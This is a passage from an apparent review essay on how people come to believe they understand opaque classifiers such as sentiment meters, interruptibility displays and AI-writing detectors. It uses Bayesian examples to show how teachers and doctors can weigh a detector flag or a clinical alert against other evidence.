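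Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, compared the illusion of understanding for human and algorithmic decision-makers. In three experiments with about 400 people each, some participants considered how a judge assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend, how a recruiter evaluates video interviews or how a radiologist reads a scan. Others considered an algorithm that does the same job. Half rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7 straight away, and half explained the process first.

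| Decider | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Diagnostic algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by about two points for humans and about one point for algorithms. They had overestimated their understanding of both, but more so for humans.

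In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether projection causes the difference. They told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk, and told others that it is very difficult. This changed how well participants thought they could assess risk themselves, and also changed their illusion of understanding the judge. Their ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points after an explanation in the "easy" group and by 0.48 in the "difficult" group. For the algorithm, the ratings fell by 0.72 and 0.91, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants' understanding of their own reasoning correlated at 0.76 with their claimed understanding of the judge, and at 0.48 with their claimed understanding of the algorithm.

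The correlation of 0.48 may reflect some projection onto algorithms, but the evidence is weak. Some people may simply give high ratings to everything, and the manipulation had no clear effect for the algorithm. Another experiment also found a difference between radiologists and algorithms. When people first listed how they differed from a radiologist, their illusion about the radiologist shrank. Listing how they differed from an algorithm made no significant difference, perhaps because they already thought of it as unlike themselves.

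The two lines of research are compatible. People may use their own choice as a first guess at what a machine will do because they have nothing better to go on, without feeling that they know how it decides. The type of machine may also matter, since a chatbot probably seems more like a person than a risk algorithm does. Projection is therefore a plausible source of users' expectations about the results of a detector that shows only a category. It explains less well why users feel that they understand how the detector works, and they may not treat such a system as they would a human judge.

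### Folk theories of AI writing

Long before they see a detector's result, many users have a theory about the thing it detects. Morgenstern and colleagues collected such theories from high school and university students in Vermont, who filled in 74 surveys, and from English Wikipedia editors, who tagged pages they believed contained AI text. The editors placed 11,882 tags and gave a reason for 6,046 of them.

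More than 90% of the students thought they could at least sometimes tell that AI had written a text, but the signs they named contradicted each other. Some pointed to flowery language and long sentences, others to plain language and short ones. Some thought errors were a sign of AI, while others thought a lack of errors was. One student mentioned both extremely formal grammar and grammatical errors.

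The sharpest contradiction was between students, who thought AI writing was neutral, unemotional and short of opinions, and editors, who complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic. Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this to different expectations, since friends should sound as if they care and an encyclopedia should not. On this account, people often suspect AI when a text does not suit its setting, which is why they so often use words such as "too" and "overly". The researchers do not say whether either group was right, and the student sample is small.

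On Wikipedia, such theories also spread through a shared essay, where editors collect typical signs and which other editors cite when they tag a page. The reasons editors gave for tagging became shorter over time. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share that named a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, while the share that cited an outside authority rose above 80%. At first this authority was mostly the essay, and later mostly a noticeboard where editors coordinate their work. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags. They began giving only a link as their reason, and the wider community followed about two months later.

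These are theories about AI writing, not about detectors. A user could be right that chatbots overuse dashes but wrong that a detector counts them. Morgenstern and colleagues did not ask how people think detectors work, so their study can't show how often users apply their beliefs about AI writing to detectors.

Users could easily explain the label "AI-generated" to themselves, since they already have a theory of what AI writing is like. If a detector flagged a flat, even-handed essay, one of the Vermont students could attribute the result to the neutral tone. If it flagged a gushing biography, a Wikipedia editor could attribute the result to the enthusiasm. The result would make sense to both of them, though they would have learned nothing about how the detector reached it.

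## Experiments on what users come to believe and why the beliefs last

Three studies asked people what they believed about a system while they were using it, and found that experience often fails to correct wrong explanations. The studies are small, with 53, 12 and 8 participants, and old, with the earliest dating from 2007. Nobody seems to have repeated any of them directly, though experiments from 2025 and 2026 test some of the same ideas on more people.

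Each system in these studies also showed users a graded scale, not just a category, so they could see roughly how strong a result was. The basic versions did not show the reasons for the result. The studies therefore test the effect of withholding reasons more directly than the effect of withholding scores.

### The working emotion meter

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, asked people to write about 100 words on a recent emotional experience. A gauge on the same web page filled up and turned greener for positive writing, and emptied and turned redder for negative writing. The page described the gauge as an algorithm that assesses the positivity or negativity of the writing.

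The gauge ran on a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The researchers trained it on 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their own mood, and kept the 600 words that best predicted the ratings. Typing one of these words changed the reading, and other words had no effect. The model ignored context, so it counted "thrilled" as positive even in "not thrilled". On new entries it explained only about a quarter of the variation in people's mood ratings, and its average error was about 16 points on the gauge's 100-point scale.

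Some participants saw only the gauge. For others, the page also coloured each word the model recognised, green for positive and orange or red for negative. Since the model did little more than add up word weights, the colours showed nearly everything about how it worked.

In the first study, 12 students thought aloud as they wrote and then answered questions. Six saw the colours while writing. The other six saw only the gauge at first and the colours afterwards, and only half of them worked out what the gauge was doing. One suspected that it responded to "tone in my voice" or that its movements were fake. The guess about voice was reasonable, since participants were speaking as they typed.

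Another participant could not interpret the meter and called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the colours, the participant explained that the meter went word by word and had reacted to "my best friend" in a passage about that friend's arrest. The reading was as wrong as before, but the participant now understood the error and seemed willing to excuse it.

The colours had the opposite effect on the participant whose remark gave the paper its title. This person had assumed, mostly correctly, that the system coded some words as positive and others as negative and took the ratio of the two. The coloured words didn't seem to fit this theory, so the participant began to doubt it.

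The second study recruited 41 people online. Going by the reported statistics, 23 saw only the gauge and 18 also saw the colours. Two of those who saw only the gauge decided it was measuring how they typed. One thought it "looked at length and speed", and the other that it reacted only to words per minute. The display made this mistake easy because the gauge moved only when the user typed, so it stopped when they paused and changed more often when they typed faster.

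Most of the others who saw only the gauge had a vague idea, consistent with its description, that the more upset the writing was, the further the gauge moved into the red. This was enough to follow the gauge, but it would not help a user predict that "not thrilled" would raise the reading.

### When the result surprises the user

Springer and Whittaker also measured expectation violation, the gap between the result a user expected and the result the system gave. Participants rated how positive or negative their writing was and how they thought the meter had rated it, and the violation was the absolute difference between the two ratings. If a user considered a text "strongly negative" (1) and thought the meter had rated it "slightly negative" (3), the violation was 2.

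People who saw only the gauge had nothing else to go on, so they judged the meter's accuracy mostly by how closely its reading matched what they expected. The larger the gap between the two, the less accurate they thought the meter was (r = −0.898). This gap accounted for about 81% of the variation in their accuracy ratings.

With the word colours, the correlation was −0.175, not significantly different from zero. This figure comes from only 18 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.59 to 0.32. Even so, the difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance alone.

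A regression combined the two groups in one equation. Let V be the expectation violation, and let W be 1 for people who saw the word colours and 0 for people who did not. The predicted accuracy rating is

rating = 6.99 − 1.41V − 1.74W + 1.06VW.

(The published table seems to have swapped the coefficients for V and W, since each fits only the other's p-value. The equation corrects this. Using them as published changes the numbers but not the overall pattern.)

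The last term is the interaction, which lets the effect of the colours depend on how surprised the user was. The equation gives these ratings:

| Expectation violation | Gauge only | Gauge and word colours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Users who agreed with the meter thought less of it if they saw the colours, while users who strongly disagreed with it thought more of it if they saw them. The effect reversed when users disagreed with the meter by about 1.6 points.

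Participants' comments suggest that this happened because satisfied users began to notice mistakes that the gauge had hidden, while surprised users could see that the meter was at least responding to their words. One satisfied user disliked that the meter "cannot understand context", and another thought it gave the word "mad" too much weight. One surprised user thought it had rated the words "almost correctly".

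Higher ratings do not necessarily mean better understanding. The satisfied users who lowered their ratings had correctly learned that the meter ignores context. The surprised users who were reassured had learned the cause of a reading they considered wrong, but that did not make the reading right. The colours moved both groups towards a moderate opinion, which may have been appropriate for a system of average quality, but the study did not test whether users could tell good readings from bad ones.

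Each participant gave all three ratings at the end of the session, so the correlations could also have arisen because people who disliked the meter remembered a larger gap. The researchers did not control who was surprised, so surprised and satisfied users may have differed in other ways.

Springer's (2019) follow-up, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, measured behaviour as well as opinions. Fifty-three people used the meter in two sessions. Three times in each session, they rated how far the gauge was from their own view and could then look at the word colours for as long as they liked. Each additional point on that rating was associated with about 7% more time looking at the colours, and the largest possible gap with about 23% more. By the end, 52 of the 53 understood that the meter rated individual words and combined the ratings, compared with half who understood the gauge in the first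 study, though the follow-up had no comparison group without colours. Most of the improvement people reported in their understanding came from the first viewing.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) also found a link between surprise and explanations in an experiment with 227 people on an invented dating site, reported in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the site told each participant that it normally found five "top picks" and then delivered two, five or ten. Detailed explanations of the algorithm increased understanding and trust when the number was higher or lower than promised. When the site delivered the promised five, short explanations worked better.

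This supports the idea that people benefit from detailed reasons mainly when something surprises them. But Sun and colleagues created the surprise by changing the number of matches people received, not the quality of the matches. The experiment also measured how well people felt they understood the system, which can differ from how well they actually understood it.

Users do not always blame the system when its output surprises them. In a small field study of smartwatches, *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) found that wearers trusted themselves when they were certain how they felt, but that data suggesting they were in a worse state sometimes worried them. Someone who feels fine but whose watch reports "stressed" may therefore doubt the watch or wonder what they have failed to notice.

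### The meter that measured nothing

A year before the working meter, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, gave people a similar-looking meter whose readings did not depend on the meaning of what they wrote. Participants described three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. The gauge took a random step each time they typed a word of more than four letters. It did not move for shorter words, so it seemed to skip uninformative ones such as "the" and "of". A slight bias also made it drift slowly towards positive or negative.

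The 12 participants rated the meter's accuracy from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). The median was 5, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate. The median for the working meter was "accurate", although its users were different people doing a different writing task.

Many participants tested the random meter, and one might expect a short test to expose it. Their comments show how a test could instead seem to confirm that it worked:

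1. The user accepts the description on the page. The question then becomes how well the algorithm reads emotions, and the user may never ask whether it reads them at all.
2. The user types a word with an obvious emotional meaning. One participant tried "father" and "trust".
3. The gauge moves at random. For this participant it went up both times. If up and down were equally likely, one user in four would see this.
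4. The user finds a reason for the movement. This participant's was "obviously thinking family = nice".
5. If the gauge does not move as expected, the user finds a reason for that too. One participant added a few positive words to a very negative paragraph, saw little change and found the meter's lack of sensitivity "somewhat impressive". Another excused a poor reading with "I did not give it enough to work with".

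Participants could therefore take a rise, a fall or no change as evidence that the meter worked. The participant who typed "father" and "trust" eventually decided the meter was wrong, but still described both words as successes.

The gauge's drift also seemed to confirm its readings. Someone who wrote mostly about bad events would find the overall reading plausible if the gauge happened to drift down. If upward and downward drift were equally common, the drift would match the tone of the writing for about half of the people who wrote mainly positive or mainly negative things.

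A calculation with invented numbers shows how much harm the excuses can do. Suppose a user is 80% sure that the meter works, which is odds of 4 to 1. A working meter would move the right way for 80% of emotional words, and a random one for 50%. A correct movement should then multiply the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a wrong one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The user tries ten words on the random meter, and five movements are correct. If all ten count, the odds become

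4 × 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.43,

so the user should be only 30% sure that the meter works. If the user excuses the five wrong movements and counts only the correct ones, the odds become

4 × 1.6⁵ ≈ 42,

and the user ends up 98% sure. Both users ran the same test and saw the same movements. More testing would only widen the gap between them.

People also tend to choose tests that their theory should pass. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) calls this a "positive test strategy" and describes a classic experiment in which people had to discover a rule about sequences of numbers. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who believed they had to go up by two might test 10, 12, 14 and be told that it fits. Such a test can never reveal that the rule is broader, but testing 10, 11, 25 would. The strategy is often sensible, for instance when what people are looking for is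 rare, but they don't usually notice that it biases what they find.

Positive testing explains only part of what happened with the random meter. In the number task, positive tests keep succeeding because the person's rule is a special case of the true one. On the random meter, about half of these tests should fail, so users also had to overlook or excuse the failures.

A better test would have given clearly different results for a working meter and a random one. For example, a user could have typed the same emotional word five times. A meter that gives each word a fixed weight should move the same way every time, but a random one with no drift would do so only once in 16 attempts. The user could also have pasted the same paragraph twice and compared the readings. These tests require the user to consider that the meter might be measuring nothing.

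Testing the working meter did not seem to affect people's opinions of it either. In the study of 41 people, 17 reported changing their writing to influence the meter. Springer and Whittaker found no significant difference between the accuracy ratings these 17 gave and those the others gave, after allowing for expectation violation and the word colours.

Some users of the random meter explained a mismatch by assuming the meter had more insight than they did. Three wrote as though it could detect how they really felt, beyond what their text showed. One thought the writing alone should have produced a nearly neutral reading, but the week had been emotionally hard, so the meter's very negative reading could seem to reflect that. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports a similar reaction to an AI partner in a game. After the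 AI made unexpected or poor decisions, some participants restricted what it could do, but others kept relying on it because they thought it might have skills they lacked.

Springer and colleagues call their study a small pilot. Four participants were contacts of the researchers, and the researchers changed the page after each session to fix the flaws that person had found. The other eight were Reddit volunteers. The study had no comparison group with a working meter, and "slightly accurate" is a weak endorsement. The study shows that people can test a random system and still think it works, but it doesn't show how common this is.

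### Newer studies of invented predictions

More recent experiments, with many more people, have tested belief in systems that predict nothing. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), participants could take one box or two. Some first heard that an AI had already predicted their choice and filled one of the boxes accordingly, although there was no prediction. Others heard that a random device had filled the box.

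In one study, 601 participants estimated the system's accuracy before they learned the outcome. Their average estimate was about 62% for the supposed AI and about 50% for the random device, the same as guessing. They had no information about the AI's record, so the word "AI" and the story around it were enough to create the belief. Exchanging messages with a chatbot before choosing made almost no difference. Users of the random meter may likewise have believed in it before they ran any tests.

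Another 201 people made the choice five times and learned after each round whether the AI had been right. For each person, the AI "predicted" the same option every time. Participants' average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58%, while its actual accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because some people happened to switch to the option it kept predicting.

This is weaker evidence of stubborn belief than it seems, because the participants' estimates were always close to the success rate they could observe, and by the last round they were almost exactly right. Their mistake was failing to see that they were making the AI's answers come true themselves. Something similar could happen with a detector if people change their behaviour in response to its results.

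People may also believe invented results more readily when the results are favourable. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing behaviour, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People rated the AI's predictions about two-thirds of a point more valid than the astrological ones on a seven-point scale, and about as valid as the personality test's. They rated unfavourable predictions 1.2 points less valid than favourable ones, whatever the source. People who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were not significantly more sceptical of the AI.

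People can go on believing that a system is doing something after experience has corrected their belief that it helps. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants were falsely told that AI would support them in a task with a computer mouse. They expected to perform better, and most later reported noticing the support, often as faster or smoother mouse movement. But afterwards they rated their performance no higher than without the supposed AI.

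### Six weeks outside a manager's office

The emotion meter experiments tested each person for less than an hour. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) followed eight workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. None had training in programming or machine learning. Screens outside their managers' offices showed whether each manager could be interrupted, on a scale from red ("very uninterruptible") to green ("very interruptible").

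To build the system, the researchers had asked each of four managers once an hour, over three months, how interruptible they were. A statistical model learned to predict the answers from keyboard and mouse use, open windows on the computer, nearby wireless networks and sound in the office. In tests on the managers' answers, it was right 94% to 98% of the time. But it could not detect whether the office door was open or whether the manager was there, so the system sometimes showed a manager as available when the office was empty.

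One group of workers saw only the coloured scale, while the other also saw up to three features that contributed most to the current result, such as talking or keyboard activity. The researchers interviewed everyone before the screens went up and four more times after that, about a week apart, asking what the system sensed and how it turned this into a colour.

Over the weeks, workers named fewer sensors, but the average number of correct ones hardly changed (2.1 in the first week and 2.0 in the last), so a larger share of their beliefs was true. They had learned by dropping wrong ideas and had not kept any new correct ones.

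Workers sometimes ruled out inputs for poor reasons. One correctly ruled out cameras, but only because they seemed "too Big Brother", not because of any evidence from the display. Another had a conversation in the manager's office, saw no change on the screen and concluded that the system did not use sound. The experiment was sensible, but the conclusion was wrong, since talking was important in all four managers' models. The worker had assumed that if sound mattered, one conversation would change the colour. In a model that combines several inputs, the others can outweigh sound.

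**Beliefs about structure hardly did.** By structure, Tullio and colleagues mean how the system gets from its sensors to a result. The workers held four different theories:

| How workers thought the display worked | Workers |
|---|---|
| The system goes through a fixed series of yes/no questions | 2 |
| The manager sets the colour by hand | 1 |
| The system recognises the current activity and looks up its importance | 2 |
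| It also compares current activity with the manager's average | 3 |

The last theory was closest to the truth, because it included past data and statistics. Workers described basically the same structure at every interview. When the display did something odd, they added to their theory. One worker, for example, supposed that the system had a "confused" state to explain why a screen kept switching between colours.

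The worker who thought the manager set the display by hand held this belief throughout the study. This worker doubted that a computer could capture everything that makes someone interruptible, and so concluded that a person must be setting the display. When the interviewer asked why the screen might be red while the manager was free, the worker explained the mismatch, which could have counted against the belief, by suggesting that the manager had finished a task but "hadn't hit the key".

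This worker was in the group that saw the features, but still thought that the manager switched the colour by hand. The worker took lines such as "talking detected" to be there to justify the manager's choice to visitors. This theory could account for any colour and any feature, so the display could not disprove it.

Workers who saw the features did not differ significantly from those who didn't in how many sensors they named or how many of these were correct. Two of the three workers with the most accurate theory had never seen the features. Those who did see them usually forgot what they learned. When they learned about a sensor from the display one week, they almost never named it in the next interview, except for sound.

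Tullio and colleagues suggest that the features were too detailed to correct workers' larger theory of how the system worked. The features showed which inputs mattered at that moment, but not how the system combined them or what it had learned from the managers' past answers. This may explain why they did less to correct users' beliefs than the word colours on the emotion meter. The meter had a simple rule, its colours showed nearly all of it, and users could change a word and watch what happened. The office workers saw a few inputs to a more complicated model and had little control over them.

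Workers kept their beliefs about structure even though several said at the end that they had little confidence in them. They may have done so because they had no better explanation and because being wrong had few consequences. In 43 short surveys completed at the screens, people reported only nine times that they had relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt. Otherwise, they could look at the door, listen for voices or judge how urgent their question was.

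Workers also had little chance to hear other theories. They rarely discussed the system, and some worried that doing so would be "cheating", although the researchers had not discouraged it. The interviews may have reinforced the beliefs too, since someone who has explained a theory to a researcher one week may repeat it the next to be consistent. Tullio and colleagues take the stable answers as a sign that their interviews were reliable, but the study cannot rule out that workers were repeating themselves for this reason.

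The study had only eight people, all from one department, with about four in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from showing the features. Unlike many real systems, this one also did not learn during the six weeks. Users of a changing system would have an even harder time, because a correct observation could be out of date within a month.

### Tests that taught users something

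Users can learn from their own tests under better conditions. For *Living Inside the Black Box*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people who had worn electronic monitors under China's community corrections system. Most wore a GPS ankle device that recorded whether they stayed within a permitted area. A recorded late check-in or boundary crossing could lead to warnings or other penalties, and wearers did not know how the authorities treated unclear cases.

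Almost all of the wearers ran small experiments. One stood still at the edge of the permitted area and watched how far the dot on a phone drifted outside. Another arrived a few minutes early and then a few minutes late for a less important check-in, and found that neither led to a penalty. A third charged the device fully and timed how long the battery lasted. Wearers also compared experiences at check-ins, and so learned from each other's mistakes without taking the same risks.

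These tests were better than those on the random meter because the wearer changed or observed one thing at a time and did not need to interpret the result. The person at the boundary knew they were not moving, so any movement of the dot had to be an error. The battery test had a plain numerical answer.

Even so, all 24 wearers remained unsure how the authorities would judge their records. They could learn how far GPS drifts, but not how an official would interpret a dot outside the boundary. The tests also left out the cases that mattered most. The person who tried arriving late did not dare do so at an important check-in, so could not know whether the same few minutes would be acceptable there. One wearer was too afraid of a heavier penalty to test anything. When unsure, many wearers stayed well inside the boundary and went home earlier than the rules required.

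Like the office workers, wearers learned more about what the system recorded than about how it made judgements. Meng and colleagues relied on the wearers' accounts and did not check them against the system's settings, so some of the wearers' rules of thumb may be wrong.

Feedback alone, even after every attempt, may not be enough to teach people to predict a system's decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions 20 times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. On average, they did better than chance only if the explanations they saw were fully correct.

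How much users learn also depends on whether they can recognise an error. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied how people's beliefs about a translation system's errors changed as they used it. People with fluent or intermediate language skills improved consistently, while those with basic skills struggled. Users relied most on noticeable errors, such as missing content or garbled sounds, and had the most trouble detecting errors about the topic.

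Language skill probably helped because it let people check some of the output. A teacher who cannot tell AI writing from human writing has no such check on a detector's results. Unless a student confesses or produces convincing drafts, the teacher may never learn whether a flag was correct, and seeing more flags will not help.

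## Using a category together with other evidence

A teacher with a flagged essay may also have drafts, earlier work and the student's own account. To weigh the flag against these, the teacher needs information that the category alone doesn't include: how common AI-written essays are, how often the detector flags human-written essays and misses AI-written ones, and whether the other evidence is independent of the flag.

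### When the condition is rare

In the school's batch of 1,000 essays, AI wrote 100, and half of the detector's flags were correct. Suppose the school collects another 1,000 essays from supervised classes, and AI wrote only 10 of them. The detector still flags 90% of the AI-written essays and 10% of the others. That makes 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about 8% of the flags are correct.

The detector is as good as before, but there are fewer AI-written essays to find and more human-written ones to flag by mistake. Even a much better detector, one that flagged only 1% of human-written essays, would give about 10 false flags along with the 9 correct ones.

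The base rate has to fit the teacher's question. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* cites surveys in which over 40% of college students said they had used generative AI for coursework within a year of ChatGPT's release. That figure is too high a starting estimate of the chance that a chatbot wrote a given essay, because coursework use also includes brainstorming and revision. But a teacher who runs only suspicious essays through the detector should start with an estimate higher than the rate for the whole class.

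### What a flag does to the odds

Odds make this calculation easier. If an essay has a 10% chance of being AI-written, the odds are 1 to 9. A result then changes the odds by a fixed factor, called the likelihood ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting that result if AI wrote the essay, divided by the chance of getting it if a person did. For the flag, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the first batch, the flag raises the odds that AI wrote the essay from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. In the supervised classes, it raises them from 1:99 to 1:11, or about 8%.

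Each score band has its own likelihood ratio. In the first batch, 20% of the AI-written essays and 6.7% of the human-written ones scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which gives a ratio of 3. The ratio is 10.8 for the next band and 72 for scores above 0.9. This is what each result does to three different starting points:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
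| No flag | 1/9 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Flag, score hidden | 9 | 8% | 50% | 90% |
| Score 0.5 to 0.7 | 3 | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| Score 0.7 to 0.9 | 10.8 | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| Score above 0.9 | 72 | 42% | 89% | 99% |

A teacher who sees only the flag has to multiply the odds by 9 for every flagged essay. That factor is three times too high for an essay in the lowest flagged band and eight times too low for one in the highest.

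Suppose again that the school allows a misconduct case only when the probability of misconduct is above 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A teacher who sees only the flag would have to be at least 31% sure beforehand to reach that threshold. A teacher who sees a score above 0.9 would have to be only about 5% sure, and one who sees a score between 0.5 and 0.7 would have to be 57% sure.

A teacher can use the same likelihood ratios for a new class as long as the detector's error rates are the same there. The error rates may differ if, for instance, the new essays are shorter or the students write in a second language.

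### Evidence that counts twice

Suppose the teacher runs the flagged essay through a second detector with the same error rates, and it also flags the essay. The teacher can multiply the odds by 9 again only if the detectors make their mistakes independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to misclassify an essay the first got wrong than any other essay. In that case, the two flags together multiply the odds by 81, which raises a starting chance of 10% to 90%.

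If the second detector is a copy of the first under another name, its flag adds nothing, and the chance that the essay is AI-written stays at 50%. Real detectors probably fall in between. For example, if the second detector also flags 95% of the AI-written essays and half of the human-written essays among those the first detector flags, its flag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and raises the chance from 50% to about 66%.

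The teacher's impression can overlap with the flag in the same way. If the essay seems suspiciously smooth and the detector responds to the same smoothness, the flag partly repeats what the teacher already noticed. A record of the student's drafts is more useful because it doesn't depend on the wording of the final text.

The order in which a teacher sees the evidence also matters. A teacher who reads the essay after seeing the flag may find it smooth because of the flag, and then count that impression as a second piece of evidence.

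### An alert for cancer patients

For some real alerts, researchers have published enough figures to do the whole calculation. In *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, before each treatment, whether any of nine symptoms would worsen within 30 days by at least three points on a ten-point scale, as rated by the patient. They then simulated an alarm for each symptom that would go off before about one treatment in ten.

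The alarm for nausea appeared when the predicted risk exceeded 22.9%. Nausea got much worse after 9.2% of treatments overall and after 28.5% of those with an alarm. The alarm caught 34.5% of these cases. In 1,000 treatments, it would catch about 32 cases, miss 60 and give 80 false alarms.

The alarm therefore raises the odds from about 1:10 to 1:2.5, a likelihood ratio of about 4. A doctor who took it to mean that the patient would get much worse would be wrong seven times in ten. It could still justify a minor precaution, such as extra anti-nausea medicine, but the same odds would hardly justify accusing a student at a school. The absence of an alarm lowers the risk only slightly, from 9.2% to about 7%.

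A doctor who sees the alarm could easily count evidence twice, because the models already use 218 features from the patient's record, including the type of treatment, laboratory results and symptoms the patient reported earlier. A doctor who then remembers that the patient felt sick last time and becomes more certain has probably counted that nausea twice. Something the patient mentions during the visit that is not in the record would be new evidence.

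Base rates also affect which alarms appear. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same 41% threshold to all nine symptoms, the system gave no alarms for nausea or anxiety, the two symptoms that worsened least often. A doctor who didn't know this might find the lack of alarms reassuring.

The models' accuracy also varied when the researchers tested them on records from 82 other cancer centres in Ontario. Accuracy here means the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For loss of appetite, the AUC ranged from 0.32 at one centre to 0.77 at another, though some of this spread may come from centres with few patients. An alarm can therefore deserve more weight at one centre than at another. No doctor acted on these alarms, so the study did not measure how doctors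 would use them.

### AI-writing detectors in schools

Teachers usually have less to go on than these doctors would. In one of the Reddit posts in *Group-Differentiated Discourse*, a student wrote that an assignment "was flagged with 96% AI on Turnitin". Since Turnitin's percentage is a share of sentences, the 96% could mean it labelled 24 of every 25 sentences as AI. It does not mean there is a 96% chance that AI wrote the assignment, or that the detector is right 96% of the time.

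The 24 sentences also share one writer's style, so they aren't 24 independent pieces of evidence. If each flagged sentence independently doubled the odds of AI authorship, 24 of them would multiply those odds by almost 17 million, and such a result would almost never be wrong. To weigh the 96% properly, the teacher would need to know how often AI-written and human-written essays of this kind score that high.

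Even researchers can misread the 96% figure. *Group-Differentiated Discourse* calls the post a "high-confidence false positive", as if the figure were the detector's confidence. It is also uncertain whether the post was a false positive. The student wrote "I didn't copy paste anything", which doesn't rule out other ways of using AI, and nobody checked the student's claim.

The study covers 3,789 posts from 2023 and 2024. Posts in student communities mentioned detectors more often than posts in teacher communities (32% versus 20%). About 77% of the posts about detectors expressed negative emotion, compared with 63% of other posts, and the difference was larger among students than among teachers. These figures don't show how most people react to a flag, because people with a grievance have more reason to post.

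In one of the quoted posts, a teacher compared detectors to dowsing rods and thought nobody should ever use them, which amounts to giving every flag a likelihood ratio of 1. At the other extreme, someone accused of using AI wrote that they had shown their teacher the document's version history, "but he still does not believe me".

A version history should usually change the teacher's mind at least a little. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of students who write their own essays can produce a long record of edits, and that 10% of those who use AI can produce a convincing one. The record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, for AI use. If a flag had raised the chance of AI use from 10% to 50%, the record would lower it to about 11%. A teacher who dismisses the record must believe either that students can easily fake one or that the flag is close to proof.

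#### How accurate the detectors are

Recent research provides only part of the information a teacher needs for this calculation. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, tested detectors on answers to two essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each wrote 200 essays per question. Hao trained a detector for each model and tested it on the essays from all seven.

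Each detector did very well on essays from the model it was trained to detect. Detectors trained on essays from one of five older models also worked on essays from the other four, with AUCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9, but they had trouble with essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini. A detector trained on essays from all seven models recognised essays from each very well.

A user who sees "no flag" can't tell whether the detector was trained on text from the chatbot a student might have used. If it wasn't, the detector may miss many more AI-written essays, and "no flag" becomes weaker evidence that a person wrote the text.

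An AUC also can't replace the error rates at the threshold in use. If essays in the same score band count as ties, the invented detector in the example has a high AUC, 0.92, but only 8% of its flags are correct when 1% of the essays are AI-written. Hao's detectors were research models tested on essays of about 500 words, so their results don't give the accuracy of Turnitin or any other commercial product.

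Error rates may also depend on the writer. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays written by non-native English speakers. If a detector with that error rate catches 90% of AI-written essays, its flag multiplies the odds that such a student used AI by only about 1.5. Hao points out that this study was small, and cites later research on a large dataset in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Both findings can be true because the detectors differed, so a school would have to find out which one applies to its own detector.

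#### What the 2026 guidance recommends

Hao works at ETS, which runs the GRE, and opposes banning detectors, arguing that "we do not ban cars because of car accidents". But Hao also writes that no detector gives definitive proof. Accuracy drops sharply for short texts, and most detectors work poorly on chatbot drafts that a person has edited. Different detectors can also give different results for the same essay, which an accused student may point out.

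The main recommendation is to add other evidence whenever possible, such as keystroke logs or a recording of the writing session. People who compose a text tend to pause, type in bursts and go back to revise. These patterns are mostly missing or look very different when someone pastes in a finished text or retypes it from another screen. This evidence is valuable because it is largely independent of the wording. Hao also suggests that schools combine take-home essays with supervised writing and set common rules so that each teacher doesn't have to decide alone.

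*Group-Differentiated Discourse* goes further and argues that schools should not use detector results as the main or only evidence in misconduct cases. It recommends staged drafts, in-class writing and conversations in which students defend their work. The two sources disagree about how much schools should rely on detectors, but neither supports punishing a student over a "96% AI" result alone.

The example supports that position for most classes. A flag that raises the chance from 10% to 50% is a good reason to ask for drafts but a poor reason to punish anyone. If the school collects drafts from everybody, the teacher also doesn't have to start by treating one student as a suspect.

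### Journalists and deepfake detectors

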